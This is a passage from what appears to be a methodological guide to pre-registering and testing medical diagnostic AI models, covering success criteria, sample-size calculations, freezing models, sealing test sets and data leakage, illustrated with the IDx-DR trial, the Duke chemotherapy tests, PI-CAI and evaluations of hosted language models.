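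Korevaar and colleagues point out that anyone can reach a goal for sensitivity alone by lowering the cut-off until nearly everyone tests positive. They therefore recommend a joint hypothesis, with a minimum for sensitivity and another for specificity.

A superiority criterion requires the model to outperform a comparator, such as radiologists or an older model, rather than meet a fixed goal. The whole confidence interval for the difference between the two must lie above zero. The plan must define the comparator precisely, because "radiologists" could mean trainees working alone at night or specialists with the patient's full history. For software that assists doctors, FDA generally prefers a comparison of doctors reading with and without it, ideally on the same cases. If the same doctors read the cases twice, the agency recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember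 the images.

Sometimes a model only needs to be about as good as the comparator, because it is faster or cheaper. A non-inferiority study fixes a margin, the largest acceptable loss of performance, and succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above minus that margin. Suppose the model and the radiologists read X-rays from 630 patients with pneumonia and disagree about 15% of them. The radiologists catch 85% of the cases and the model 84%, so the difference is −1 percentage point, with an interval from −4 to +2. The model is non-inferior with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3, so a team that chose its margin after seeing the interval could almost always pick one that the model met. Digital Diagnostics' *Computer Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy Compared to Clinical Examination*, a registry entry, states the hypothesis that the company's software is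 "not inferior" to an eye examination by an ophthalmologist, which can be tested only once a margin is set.

A success criterion can be fixed in advance and still be arbitrary. Korevaar and colleagues argue that it should be based on what happens to patients after a wrong result. Their example is a study by Cohen and colleagues of rules for diagnosing streptococcal throat infection in children. About 35 of every 100 children with a sore throat have the infection, but at least 60 get antibiotics. Experts wanted a rule to catch 80 to 90% of infections, and Cohen's team chose 85%, which means treating about 30 of the 35 infected children. The team also wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children. At most 10 of the 65 children without the infection can therefore be given antibiotics, which requires a specificity of about 85%.

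None of the rules passed. One had estimates above 85% on both measures, but its confidence intervals extended below that level. Cohen's team had used an existing dataset without calculating a sample size, and acknowledged that the study might have been too small.

A success criterion can also come from a survey of clinicians or from the error rate of an older test. Korevaar and colleagues describe a survey in which 67 of 84 paediatricians would accept missing no more than 5% of streptococcal infections. When ruling out a blood clot in the lung without a scan, doctors commonly accept that up to 3% of patients with a negative result will have a clot within three months, because the rate was about the same after a negative result on the older test, an X-ray of the lung's arteries. All these methods involve judgement, and two sensible teams could set different criteria. But if a paper gives the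 reason for its criterion, readers can dispute that reason, which they can't do if it just calls 84% "high".

The reason for a non-inferiority margin should be just as concrete. A margin of 5 points means accepting up to five more missed cases per 100 patients with pneumonia. The team would have to argue that a benefit, such as getting a result within a minute at night, justifies the additional missed cases.

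### Missing results, subgroups and several tests

Some patients will have no result from the model, usually because the image is too poor, and others will have no diagnosis from the reference standard. Excluding either group can bias the results in the model's favour. For example, a blurred X-ray often comes from someone too ill to hold still.

AEYE Health's main analysis leaves out patients whose photographs the software can't read. A second analysis counts their results as negative when calculating sensitivity and as positive when calculating specificity, so the software is counted as wrong either way. This is harsh, but easy to carry out and hard to dispute. If a patient's diagnosis is missing, nobody knows whether the model was right, and the equivalent precaution is to assume it was wrong in every such case.

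A study large enough for its main question is usually too small to answer questions about subgroups. If a quarter of the 226 pneumonia patients have portable X-rays, the estimate of sensitivity in that group will be uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction. FDA wants results for clinically important groups but doesn't expect each to be large enough for a firm conclusion, unless the manufacturer makes a claim about that group. Naming the groups in advance keeps the team from presenting the best result from twenty subgroups as if only that one had been of interest.

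If the manufacturer makes several claims, FDA expects the plan to include a statistical correction. With five independent claims, each with a 2.5% risk of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is about 12%. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 2.5% risk by the number of claims, which leaves 0.5% for each.

Sensitivity and specificity don't need this correction when the study succeeds only if both pass their tests, an arrangement called an intersection–union test. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort Diagnostic Accuracy Study* (2025) describes this as the standard method for evaluating a single diagnostic test against minimum values. If the model's true sensitivity is too low, the study can succeed only if the sensitivity test wrongly passes the model, which happens at most 2.5% of the time, however high the specificity is.

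Looking at the results partway through a study can also give it an extra chance to succeed, so the plan should specify when this will happen and what may change afterwards. AEYE Health allowed for one such look, after which it could enrol up to 774 people instead of the minimum of 350.

### How many patients

Suppose the pneumonia team wants to show that sensitivity is above 80% and expects the true value to be 88%. The team accepts a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of success if the true sensitivity is 88%.

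Let n be the number of patients with pneumonia. If true sensitivity were 80%, the observed sensitivity would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or 0.4/√n. To keep the chance of wrongly declaring success at 2.5% in that case, the plan has to require an observed sensitivity of at least 0.80 + 0.784/√n, which is 1.96 standard errors above 80%.

If true sensitivity is 88%, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / n), or 0.325/√n. For a 90% chance of clearing the bar, the bar has to be 1.28 standard errors below 88%, at 0.88 − 0.416/√n. Setting the two expressions equal gives √n = 1.2 / 0.08, which is about 15. Without rounding along the way, n comes to just over 225, so the team needs 226 patients with pneumonia. The general formula, with p₀ for the goal and p₁ for the expected value, is:

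n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With 226 patients, the model has to detect the condition in at least 193 to meet the 85.2% threshold. A study can therefore have a goal of 80% and still need an observed sensitivity of about 85% to succeed, so readers can easily confuse the two numbers.

If 20% of patients have pneumonia, the team needs about 226 / 0.2 = 1,130 patients in total. This number depends heavily on the expected sensitivity and on how common the disease is.

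| Expected sensitivity (goal 80%) | Patients with the disease | Total at 20% prevalence | Total at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 617 | 3,085 | 12,340 |
| 88% | 226 | 1,130 | 4,520 |
| 90% | 137 | 685 | 2,740 |

A team short of money will be tempted to expect a sensitivity of 90%, because a higher expected sensitivity means enrolling fewer patients. If the true sensitivity is 88%, a study of that size has about a 68% chance of success instead of the planned 90%. The sensitivity measured on the tuning data will probably be a little too high, so it is prudent to plan for a somewhat lower figure.

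A group of 1,130 will also include 226 patients with pneumonia only on average, and about half the time it will include fewer. The team can keep enrolling until it has 226, as in the table of entries, or start with about 1,250 to be 95% sure of having enough. It should add more if it expects some diagnoses to be missing.

The same 1,130 patients include about 904 without pneumonia. If true specificity is 90%, this number gives a more than 99% chance of showing that specificity exceeds 85%, so the chance of meeting both criteria stays close to 90%. If each test had only 90% power, the chance of meeting both would be 81%.

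Some studies have no performance target and only need a precise estimate. For these, *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (2023) bases the sample size on the width of the confidence interval. If the expected sensitivity is 88%, an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires about 163 patients with the disease.

These calculations take a few minutes, but most researchers don't report any. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies in which at most 11% justified their sample size and 12% reported a statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims.

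### A full example: the IDx-DR trial

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Site staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. An outside contractor had frozen the software before the trial began.

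The target condition was more than mild retinopathy, on the same severity scale that AEYE Health later used. Three readers at a specialist centre, who didn't see the software's output, graded separate, wider photographs taken by professional photographers, and the majority decided. The investigators' secondary definition also counted swelling visible only on a retinal scan. Sensitivity was 87.2% under the primary definition and 85.9% under the secondary one.

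Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the procedures. The centre could not grade 40 of them, and the software could not read the images of another 33, leaving 819 for the main analysis.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | 75% | 77.5% |
| Alternative, published as the "endpoint" | 85% | 82.5% |
| Patients required | 149 | 682 |
| Patients analysed | 198 | 621 |
| Result (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8 to 91.2) | 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7) |
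| Worst case for 40 ungraded patients | 80.7% (76.7 to 84.2) | 89.8% (85.9 to 92.7) |

The lower limit for sensitivity, 81.8%, exceeded the null hypothesis of 75% stated in the Methods, so the system met that endpoint. The abstract is confusing on this point because it puts ">85%" beside the sensitivity when it reports that the system exceeded its "superiority endpoints". The 85% was the alternative hypothesis, the value the investigators used to calculate the sample size. The formula above gives exactly their 149 patients for a goal of 75%, an expected value of 85% and 85% power. It also gives their 682 for specificity, at 90% power.

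So the trial succeeded by its own rule, which required rejecting both null hypotheses. It showed that sensitivity was above 75%, but not that it was above 85%. If the true sensitivity were exactly 85%, a trial of this size would produce a sensitivity at least this high about one time in five. If the true sensitivity were 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,600 patients with retinopathy to have 90% power to show that it exceeds 85%. The specificity result is stronger, since its lower limit of 88.3% is above both its null value and 82.5%. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, an online copy of the FDA's decision summary, calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds", which adds to the confusion.

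Abràmoff and colleagues explain the alternative values as "reflecting anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements", which doesn't show why 75% would be good enough for patients. They mention earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. All three are below 75%, which would make a decent argument for the goal, but they don't make that argument.

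Three years later, AEYE Health set higher goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. IDx-DR's lower limit of 81.8% would have narrowly missed the sensitivity goal. Yet AEYE Health required only 66 patients with the condition, fewer than half the number IDx had planned for. A sample that small is enough only if the software's true sensitivity is about 95%, because it has to detect the condition in at least 61 of the 66 patients.

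The IDx-DR plan also allowed the investigators to switch partway through recruitment to enrolling people with poorly controlled blood sugar, so that they could find enough people with retinopathy. The statistician who made the switch didn't know the software's results or anyone's diagnosis. The 319 participants enrolled this way supplied 101 of the 198 cases, but they were not typical of people with diabetes, so the plan included a correction to specificity, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%. Readers would have good reason to distrust that increase if the investigators had thought of the correction after seeing the results.

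In the worst-case analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software had been wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. The lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity both stayed above the null hypotheses, but the interval for sensitivity looks too narrow. The software had caught 173 cases, so the worst-case sensitivity of 80.7% implies about 214 patients with the condition. An ordinary interval for that many runs from about 75% to 86%, which would have made the result borderline. According to the FDA's summary, the analysis instead assumed that all the ungraded patients had retinopathy, and their number is given as 35 in one place and 40 in another. The paper's description is more plausible, because adding only patients with the disease could not have changed the specificity.

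The worst case did not include the 33 patients with unreadable images, ten of whom had more than mild retinopathy. Leaving these ten out gives an observed sensitivity of 173 out of 198, or 87.4%. Counting them as missed, as in AEYE Health's second analysis, gives 83.2%. But the instructions for IDx-DR are to retest or refer anyone without a result, so one could also count them as caught, which gives 88.0%. Each rule is defensible, and the difference of nearly five points between the lowest and highest results is about as much as a team could gain by picking the best of 20 unrelated models on 200 patients.

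### Planning before the model exists

IDx had a finished product to test, but most projects begin with data and no model, and developers may try hundreds of settings before they have anything worth testing. They often object that this work is too exploratory to plan. Having to specify the model in advance would stop them from learning from the data, but a plan they can change whenever they learn something hardly restrains them.

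Hofman and colleagues split the plan into two forms. Developers complete the first before they train any model. In it, they state the research question, the outcome, the information the model may use, how they will construct the training and test data, any filtering or transformation, the metrics with their cut-offs, and the simpler methods the model has to beat. Before filling it in, they may look for missing values and check how each variable is distributed, but they may not examine how any variable relates to the outcome.

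They then build the model however they like and, once it is finished but before testing it, complete the second form. This records the type of model, its settings, how they trained it, whether they have ever had access to the test data, any secondary analyses, and any changes since the first form. For the pneumonia study, the first form would cover nearly everything in the table of entries, including the rule for choosing the cut-off. The second would add the version of the model and the cut-off itself.

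Hofman's six doctoral students used these forms in individual 90-minute sessions. They had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible predictors. The students had received the data beforehand with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could get to know the variables without seeing which ones predicted depression.

Several students found it hard to commit to a plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, one predicting a category and the other a number. Others were unsure how to fill in missing values, and one who planned to convert a graded answer to yes or no had to be reminded to specify the cutoff. The researchers think that, without having to register a plan, several students would have tried both versions of the problem and chosen between them based on the training results. One student registered a plan to replace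 missing values with the average, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan.

These sessions can't show that the forms make published results more accurate. But the participants had training in the field and a researcher with them throughout. If they still gave vague answers, a hospital team filling in a form alone probably will too, so it makes sense to have someone outside the team read the draft and ask what each entry leaves unspecified.

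Five of the six students saw benefits in the procedure, but all six saw obstacles. One worried about losing creativity. Another thought a better metric might turn up during development, and a third didn't see how to specify in advance which variables the model would use.

Pre-specification need not limit developers' creativity much. A fair test requires that the test patients play no part in choosing the model, but developers can try any number of models on other data. Hullman writes that fixing the type of model in advance "can be needlessly restrictive" when the aim is prediction. One student suggested moving the question about model type to the first form, but Hofman's team disagreed, except for studies about a particular type of model. Developers can also register a procedure for choosing variables, such as "keep the 20 variables that most improve AUC in cross-validation on the training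 data", instead of listing the variables themselves.

The concern about metrics is stronger, because developers learn things during tuning that change what they want to measure. The second form lets them switch metrics if they declare the change before the test. This is a weaker safeguard than forbidding changes, since the researcher in Hofman's social media example could still declare a switch to the easy question after tuning. But a reader could compare the two forms and see that the researcher had abandoned a harder question. In a clinical study, developers also have less excuse to change the main metric, because it should follow from the intended use, and they learn little about how much harm a missed pneumonia does from building a model.

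Some work is too exploratory for a plan. One student realised during the interview that an earlier project on how a type of language model behaves had been a search for something to explain, with no hypothesis to test. Hofman and colleagues don't think such work should be pre-registered. If it produces a promising model or a surprising subgroup, the researchers can then write a plan to test that finding on new patients.

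## Freezing the model and keeping the test set from its developers

The pneumonia plan names a model and a cut-off, but after a disappointing first run the engineer could still swap in another model file, and readers of the paper would not know. Investigators therefore need to prove which model they tested and keep the test data from the developers until that model is final.

### What to freeze, and how to prove it

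Freezing the weights alone is not enough. The pneumonia software shrinks each X-ray and rescales its brightness before the network processes it, and a different resizing method might move a patient's score from 0.41 to 0.39. At the planned cut-off of 0.4, that patient changes from positive to negative. The team has to freeze everything that can change a result:

- the weights, including those of every network if the software averages several;
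- the preprocessing, with constants such as average brightness taken from the training data;
- the versions of the software and the libraries it uses;
- the cut-off;
- the rules for rejected inputs, such as blurred images or a second X-ray of the same patient.

The rules for rejecting images are easy to forget when freezing a model. Suppose the model catches 190 of 226 pneumonia patients, or 84%, just short of the study's target. The team then tightens its image-quality filter, which rejects the images of 20 of these patients, including 12 whom the model had missed. Sensitivity rises to 182 of 206, or 88%, and the study succeeds, although the network hasn't changed. A plan that counts rejected images as errors removes the incentive to do this.

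The easiest way to prove that a file hasn't changed is with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single model weight gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. If the team publishes the hash before the test and releases the file afterwards, anyone can check that the two match.

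However, a hash proves only that the file existed by a certain date. A team could deposit the hashes of 20 models, test them all and release only the best one. The team therefore has to state in the public record how many models it will test, and whoever runs the test should calculate the hash of the file they run.

Investigators can also use hashes to detect changes to the test data. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026), a study of three models trained on gene activity, recorded SHA-256 hashes of the labels and of the list that assigned each item to training or testing. In a hospital study, the label hash would reveal whether anyone had relabelled a few doubtful patients after seeing the results. The gene-activity study also checked that repeated runs gave the same output before it ran its single final test.

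Depositing the complete software with a third party, such as an archive or an independent statistician, goes further than a hash because someone else can rerun it, and public release goes further still. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of machine learning models*, propose what they call registered models. As with Hofman's two forms, the team can build the model freely. It must then publicly deposit the weights and every preprocessing step before recruiting patients for the external test, so nobody can have tuned the model to those patients.

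Gallitto and colleagues also address how to divide a fixed number of participants between building and testing. Their program refits the model as data arrive, for instance after every ten participants, and estimates how much more data would improve it. It also calculates whether enough participants remain for a conclusive test. Building stops when the expected improvement is negligible or when the test would otherwise become too small. On data from more than 3,000 people in four datasets, this rule found good stopping points. But the calculation covers only a test of whether the model predicts better than chance, which is a low standard in medicine. The pneumonia team would have to replace that standard with its own goal and reserve about 1,130 patients for the test.

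Some teams can't publish their model's weights, either because a company fears copying or because a large model can memorise parts of its training records, which is a privacy risk. Publishing a hash of the weights and depositing the weights privately is a reasonable substitute.

### The Duke chemotherapy tests

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published tests that used gene activity in a tumour to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work. They had built the tests by comparing the laboratory-grown cancer cells most sensitive to each drug with the most resistant ones. *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, describes what went wrong.

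Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the Duke team's results because their colleagues wanted to use the tests. After seven months of correspondence with the team, they still couldn't. They found that the Duke team had mixed training and test data, and that some gene lists were off by one row. A figure for the drug pemetrexed had the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" reversed, an error that would direct the drug to the wrong patients if it got into a test. For another drug, cisplatin, the Duke team had cited four genes as evidence that the test made biological sense, but Baggerly and Coombes could not get those genes from the data.

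The models were also not locked. The Duke team applied different cut-offs to breast and ovarian tumours without explaining how it had chosen them, so the two checks can't have tested one finished model. The researchers didn't report in either paper with checks on patients' tumours that they were blind to the patients' responses when they calculated the predictions.

Duke nevertheless began using the tests to choose patients' treatment in 2007. Three trials, two in lung cancer and one in breast cancer, were to enrol 467 people in total. One of the lung trials used the cisplatin test, although the team had not reported checking it on lung tumours from patients. The other used the pemetrexed test, which the team had checked only on 17 lung cancer cell lines. Five months after that trial opened, Potti wrote in a grant application that it was "probably a little bit premature" to sort patients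 with the test.

Baggerly and Coombes published a full analysis in 2009, and the US National Cancer Institute also raised concerns. Duke suspended the trials that October, restarted them in February 2010 while the dispute continued, and suspended them again in July, by which time 127 patients had enrolled. It ended all three trials between November 2010 and February 2011. Journals retracted the main papers, and one retraction notice included an acknowledgment that validation data had been corrupted.

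The Institute of Medicine committee recommended that researchers confirm a test of this kind on samples not used to build it. Where feasible, the researchers should not see the outcomes until they have locked the computational procedures and applied the test. They should also make the data and code available. Once a test has entered a clinical trial, any change to it requires a return to the validation stage, and a substantial change may require restarting the trial.

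A locked test with a shifted gene list or corrupted data would probably have failed on blinded samples held by someone else, before it influenced anyone's treatment. Locking would not have corrected the list or stopped anyone from corrupting the data. A related Duke lung cancer test supports the value of outside checks. When the National Cancer Institute obtained that test's data and code, it found the model unstable and couldn't reproduce an earlier validation exercise.

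### Building the test set

A test set must not share patients with the training set, even if the images differ. The public training data of PI-CAI, a large study of prostate MRI, contain 1,500 examinations of 1,476 men, so a random split by examination could put the same man in both the training and test sets. The organisers took only one examination per man for the hidden test set.

Splitting patients at random puts patients from the same hospitals, scanned on the same machines, in both the training and test sets. Testing at other hospitals is harder for the model and more informative. With data from several sites, developers can hold out each site in turn, test a model trained on the other sites there, and then train the final model on data from all sites. *Advancing the beneficial use of machine learning in health care and medicine* recommends this approach, followed by tests on entirely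 separate datasets.

Testing on data from a later period at the same hospital is a weaker alternative, but it shows whether the model still works when equipment and patients change. *From assistant to collaborator*, a 2026 review of AI in kidney disease, counts a separately collected later dataset as external, but not the last part of the dataset used for training. By this definition, 22 of 83 studies had an external test.

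The people who assign the reference labels should not see the model's output, and should finish before anyone runs the model. Rechecking only the cases where the model and the label disagree is a mistake, because accuracy can then only go up. In the first pneumonia study, the model was apparently wrong about 120 of 1,000 patients. Suppose the panel rechecks those 120 and decides that the model was right about 20 of them. Accuracy rises from 88% to 90%. Each correction may be justified, but nobody has rechecked the other 880 patients, where the model and the panel may have made the same mistakes.

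### How test information reaches the model

Leakage means that information about the test patients or their outcomes reaches the model during development. It can happen without anyone opening the test set on purpose.

| Route | Example in the pneumonia study | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient on both sides | A first X-ray in training, a follow-up in the test set | Split by patient |
| Shared preprocessing | Brightness rescaled with the average of all 20,000 X-rays | Calculate constants from training data only |
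| Early selection | Predictors chosen on the whole dataset before the split | Split first |
| Inputs that reveal the diagnosis | An antibiotic order placed after the doctor diagnosed pneumonia | Use only data available when the model would run |
| Copies between datasets | Two public collections that include the same X-rays | Compare patient numbers and image hashes |

Gallitto and colleagues give a subtle example of shared preprocessing from brain imaging, where researchers align every scan to a template made from all participants, including those in the test set. Overlap between datasets is also a risk. The public PI-CAI data include 328 examinations from an older contest, ProstateX, so developers who train on PI-CAI and then test on ProstateX may be testing on some of the men they trained on.

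In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks* (2021), Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when one person's data appears in both the training and test sets. A brain MRI consists of many image slices, and neighbouring slices look much alike. The researchers trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, splitting the data either by slice or by person. Splitting by slice raised the measured accuracy by 29 to 55 percentage points, depending on the dataset. They then gave people random diagnoses, which no model can predict. Accuracy was 50% with a split by person, as expected, but about 96% with a split by slice, because the networks had learned to recognise people whose other slices were in the training set with their labels.

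If another hospital holds the test data, developers can't use those data when they compute an average or build a template. Sealing the data doesn't help with inputs that reveal the diagnosis, such as an antibiotic order, because the other hospital's records will contain them too. The model would look excellent on the sealed data and fail in the emergency department, where the doctor has not yet ordered antibiotics.

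### Ways to seal the data

The simplest way to keep the test set from the developers is to give it to a custodian, such as a statistician outside the team, who receives the frozen software and runs it on the data. The FDA asks companies for a similar separation when they test on stored data. Using a custodian suits a single study because it needs little more than a secure computer and a log of every run. However, everyone has to trust the custodian, who may work in the same building as the developers.

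Organisers of online contests often let contestants download the test images and hide only the labels. In the lung cancer competition, a contestant worked out every hidden diagnosis from the scores, so *A template and tutorial for preregistering studies using passive smartphone measures* goes too far in describing this approach as a guarantee that nobody can overfit to the test set. People can also label the images by hand. ProstateX released its 140 test examinations without labels, and PI-CAI's 2022 study plan, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists at Prostate Cancer Detection in MRI*, gives this as a reason not to draw firm conclusions from ProstateX's results.

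A server that runs submitted code keeps the images hidden as well. Developers upload their software, and the server runs it without an internet connection so that it can't send the images out. Only the scores come back, so nobody can edit the predictions by hand.

Investigators can also use code to restrict access to the test set. In two of the three studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026), which concerned models of simulated fluid flow, the data-loading program opened the test set only if the plan was already in the project's dated version history, had not been changed since, and the request came from the final evaluation script. Modgil recorded the hash of every model before opening the data. In one of the studies, the method worked in three of five fresh runs, short of the planned four, and Modgil reported the hypothesis as only partially supported.

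| Seal | Who controls the data | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Someone outside the team | Developers seeing test patients | Depends on the custodian's independence |
| Server that runs code | The organisers | The same, for many teams at once | Costly, and every score reveals a little |
| Software lock | The developers | Opening the data by accident or too early | The developers can remove it |

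Modgil both wrote the lock and held the data, so the lock protected against haste and mistakes but not dishonesty. A hospital could combine methods by encrypting the test set and giving the key to a custodian, who would release the key only once the registry contained a dated plan and a model's hash.

### PI-CAI: a clinical study on a sealed server

PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI) was a public contest and clinical study that compared AI with radiologists at detecting clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI. According to PI-CAI's *Phases and Rules*, teams trained their algorithms on 1,500 public examinations and could upload one algorithm a week. The server ran it on 100 hidden tuning examinations and posted the score on a public leaderboard. At the end, each team could submit one algorithm for testing on 1,000 hidden examinations. The organisers chose the best five, retrained them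 with another 7,607 private examinations, and tested them again. Staff of the organising hospitals could take part but could not win.

The separate tuning set was useful. *Anatomically guided self-adapting deep neural network for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* (Karagoz, Alis and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry that ranked first on the tuning leaderboard at submission and third on the test set. Its AUC barely changed (0.888 and 0.889), but its average precision, which measures how well it located individual tumours, fell from 0.732 to 0.614. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because the tuning set's 100 men included few tumours and the leaderboard favours lucky entries. Average precision also depends on how common cancer is, which may have differed between the two sets.

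The organisers registered the study on ClinicalTrials.gov as NCT05489341. They announced the registration on PI-CAI's website on 8 August 2022, eight weeks after opening the tuning leaderboard but more than two months before the planned start of testing. The examinations dated from 2012 to 2021, so the organisers already held the diagnoses and the radiologists' original readings, but the AI results did not yet exist.

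According to PI-CAI's description of its data, the organisers used the same 1,000 test examinations to choose the best five algorithms and to make the final comparison. This reuse weakens the separation between the test set and the development of the algorithms. The effect is probably small, because choosing among a few dozen similar algorithms on 1,000 men would raise the measured AUC by roughly 0.01, and retraining would remove some of that. A second hidden test set would have avoided this problem.

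*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the final system, which combined the five algorithms. In one of the two main comparisons, 62 radiologists from 20 countries each read 100 of 400 selected test examinations. The AI's AUC was 0.91 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.94) and the radiologists' was 0.86 (Grobholz, Burn and Prause, 2025, *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*). The plan had set a non-inferiority margin of 0.05 and allowed a test of superiority if the AI met it. The AI met the margin and passed the superiority test.

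Comparing the AI's sensitivity and specificity with the radiologists' required a cut-off for each. Radiologists score suspicion from 1 to 5 and usually treat 3 or more as positive. In *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2024), this cut-off gave them a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 57.7%. The AI had no cut-off of its own, so the plan gave a rule for setting one on the test set that matched either the radiologists' sensitivity or their specificity. The AI detected 6.8% more of the significant cancers at the same specificity and raised far fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity.

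This rule is fair for comparing the AI with radiologists. The cut-off that matches their sensitivity depends only on the men with cancer, and specificity is then measured in the men without it, so the result isn't inflated as it is when investigators search for the best Youden index. But no hospital could have used that cut-off, because finding it required the test patients' diagnoses. PI-CAI locked the models but not the operating point, so its results don't show how many cancers the AI would miss at a cut-off chosen beforehand.

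*AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a 2025 study of a commercial product, did fix the cut-off in advance. On 252 patients from six UK sites, the software had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67%, figures that a similar hospital could use directly. However, the study's non-inferiority margin was 10 percentage points, twice PI-CAI's, so the software's AUC of 0.91 counted as non-inferior to the radiologists' 0.95.

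PI-CAI's other main comparison was between the AI and radiologists' routine-care readings of all 1,000 examinations, made with access to the patient's history and colleagues' advice. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, specificity was 68.9% for the AI and 69.0% for the radiologists. Saha and colleagues concluded that the study had not confirmed non-inferiority, and The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reported the same. However, Antoniou points out in *Improved Prostate Cancer Diagnosis with AI* that the lower end of the interval for the difference was only −0.04, which is inside the margin.

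The 2022 plan may explain this. For AUC, it required the AI to score higher than the radiologists as well as stay within the margin. If the team applied the same rule to specificity, a shortfall of a tenth of a percentage point was enough for the AI to fail. The usual definition of non-inferiority allows a small loss, and the AI would have passed under it. A team without a written rule could have chosen that definition after seeing the result.

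### Hosted language models

Investigators who test a language model over the internet usually can't freeze it. The model runs on a company's servers, so they don't have the weights and can't calculate a hash of them. The company may also replace the model during the study. If one version detects a disease in 88% of the first 500 patients who have it and its replacement detects it in 80% of the next 500, the study will report a sensitivity of 84%, which is wrong for both versions.

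Such changes can be large. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The task wasn't medical, and other abilities changed less, but the investigators could not have predicted which ones would change.

Companies often offer dated versions of a model as well as a general name that leads to the latest one, so the plan should name a dated version. The team should save every request with its date and settings, and run all the patients within a few days. It can also send the same 50 reference cases at the beginning and end to detect a change in the model. Because language models sometimes answer the same question differently by chance, the team needs to repeat these cases to learn how much variation is normal.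 Other researchers can't run the same version once the company retires it. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem because the team can keep a copy.

Developers also have to freeze the prompt, meaning the instructions sent with each case. A team that tries 20 wordings on the test patients and reports the best one is picking the best of 20 models. The same goes for any rule that turns the model's written answer into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

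Public test questions raise a different problem, because the model may have seen the answers in training. Suppose a model could answer 70% of exam questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It will get those right and 70% of the others, for a score of 79%. Investigators usually can't rule this out by searching the training data, because companies rarely release it.

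Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs that models rely on familiar answers. In 68 multiple-choice medical questions, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. The accuracy of six models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points. This suggests that the original scores overstated how well some of the models could reason about a patient, though it doesn't prove that they had memorised the questions, since the new version may be harder for anyone.

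Investigators can avoid contamination by using unpublished cases from after the model's training ended. They should also turn off web search, which could let the model look up a published case. Sending the cases to a hosted model gives the company that runs it a copy, so the hospital needs an agreement that the company will not keep the cases or train on them. The reference labels should stay with the hospital.

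### Unsuitable patients and wrong diagnoses

A test set that developers never see can still be unrepresentative of the patients the model will be used on. More than 93% of the examinations in PI-CAI came from one manufacturer's scanners, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2024), and all came from the Netherlands or Norway. The results may not apply to hospitals that use other scanners.

PI-CAI's exclusions probably made the task easier too. The organisers left out poor scans and cancers invisible on MRI. They also left out men whose first examination seemed negative but who were found to have cancer during follow-up, unless an expert could confirm that the cancer had been there at the start. Of the 400 men in the radiologists' comparison, 133 had significant cancer, and the radiologists caught 89.4% of them on average. Adding ten men whose cancers all the radiologists missed would have lowered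 their sensitivity to 83%. The AI's sensitivity would probably have fallen as well, so the exclusions affect the absolute figures more than the comparison.

Sealing the test set also doesn't correct a poor reference standard, such as the routine reports against which Hofmeister's pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.985. For prostate cancer, the radiologist's routine reading helps determine who has a biopsy, so a cancer that the radiologist overlooks may never enter the records. This probably helps explain why the routine readings had a sensitivity of 96.1%, well above the 89.4% in the comparison with 62 radiologists. Missing these cancers also puts the AI at a disadvantage, because a cancer that only the AI spotted could count as a false alarm. PI-CAI reduced the problem by following patients for at least three years and by taking up to 40% of the hidden cases from a study that biopsied even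 men with negative scans. The UK study assumed that men with a negative MRI and no biopsy were free of significant cancer.

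## Opening the test set once and reporting departures from the plan

Once the pneumonia team has frozen its model and given the test patients' data to a custodian, only the test remains. Nobody can forget a result after seeing it, so the team should find as many mistakes as it can before running the test.

### The opening, step by step

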